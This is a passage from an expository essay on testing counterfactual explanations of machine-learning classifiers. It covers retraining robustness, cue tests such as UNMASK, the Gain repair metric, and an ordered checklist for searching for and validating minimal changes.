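Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between helping people understand a model's local decision boundary and recommending what to do next, and study only the second. A recommendation should survive retraining, because the bank may have a new model by the time the applicant returns. But someone contesting a refusal wants to know about the model the bank used. If the decision depended on an accident of training, that may be their best ground for complaint, and a program that discards changes which fail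 on retrained copies would conceal it.

The test can also pass explanations it should reject. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a meaningless pattern would pass if it fooled every classifier trained on the same data. Passing therefore doesn't show that people would recognise what changed, or that no smaller change would alter the prediction.

### Changing the feature itself

An explanation also implies predictions about other inputs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* gives an example in which a search meant to make a classifier classify a face as smiling left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark more opaque. A developer could test whether the classifier generally relies on the watermark by adding it to a thousand other unsmiling faces, removing it from smiling ones, and counting how many decisions change. This test uses the original model and no search, so neither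 the optimiser nor an image generator can affect the result.

Tests on text can start with existing examples. *UNMASK* (2026) screens suspected shortcuts using training texts that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. If the model relies on the cue, it should wrongly predict the associated label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. Suppose a famous director's name is associated with positive film reviews. Among negative reviews, the model labels as positive 40 of the 200 that contain the name (20%) and 80 of the 1,000 that don't (8%), a difference of about five standard errors. *UNMASK* excludes cues that show no significant difference before it generates any counterfactuals. The name may appear in reviews that are harder to classify for other reasons, so establishing that it matters still requires an edit that adds or removes only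 the name.

Deleting a feature from the data and retraining is less reliable. If income and savings rise together among the lender's customers, a new model without income can use savings instead and make nearly the same decisions, even if the old model relied on income. The 2026 paper found signs of similar redundancy inside image networks. When the researchers removed the direction for a planted shortcut from the network's representation and retrained the classifier on top, they eliminated 53% of its errors on Square and 23% on the blond-hair task. Training on counterfactual images instead eliminated 85% and 71%. They attribute the gap to the network storing the same concept along several directions.

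They consider this kind of repair the most trustworthy test of an explanation method. An oracle or a person picks out the edits that changed only the shortcut, and the classifier trains on the edited images with their original labels. The score, called Gain, is the share of the classifier's errors on balanced test data that this training removes. Accuracy rose from 74% to 87% on the images of three-digit numbers, and from 57% to 64% for a classifier that distinguished crocodiles from lizards partly by their surroundings.

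The researchers' claim that Gain is immune to meaningless edits, because the classifier learns nothing from them, seems too strong. Ilyas and colleagues trained accurate networks on faint edits that people couldn't interpret. In the 2026 results for Square, DiME flipped both the classifier and its copy on only 8% of the images, yet its Gain was 69%. The researchers note that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. Gain can show that a set of explanations was useful for repair, but not that any particular one was faithful.

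### An order for the tests

A failure on a retrained copy is hard to interpret if the search may have missed a smaller change. The tests that expose search error should therefore come first:

1. Before explaining real decisions, try the whole procedure on a small model with a known nearest point, on several models that demonstrably use a planted shortcut, and on a model with random weights. Failures at this stage may reveal faults in the program.
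2. For a real decision, run the deployed model on the exact figures that the person will receive.
3. Repeat the search with different starting points, step sizes and seeds. Keep the smallest valid change and restore any features it didn't need to alter.
4. Use an exact solver to prove that nothing is smaller, or at least to limit how much smaller a change could be. If the remaining gap is large, describe the result as a change that would have worked, not as the smallest.
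5. Look for ties among changes of nearly the same size, and report the different features they involve.
6. Change the named features in other inputs to the deployed model, to find out whether the result applies beyond this one decision.
7. Extend the change slightly past the boundary and try it on retrained copies that gave the original input the same class as the deployed model did.

A developer can add Altmeyer and colleagues' energy-based score to check whether the changed input is typical of what the model has learned. If a change proven to be the smallest fails on most copies of the model, search error can't be the reason, and the developer can look for the cause in the deployed model's weights.
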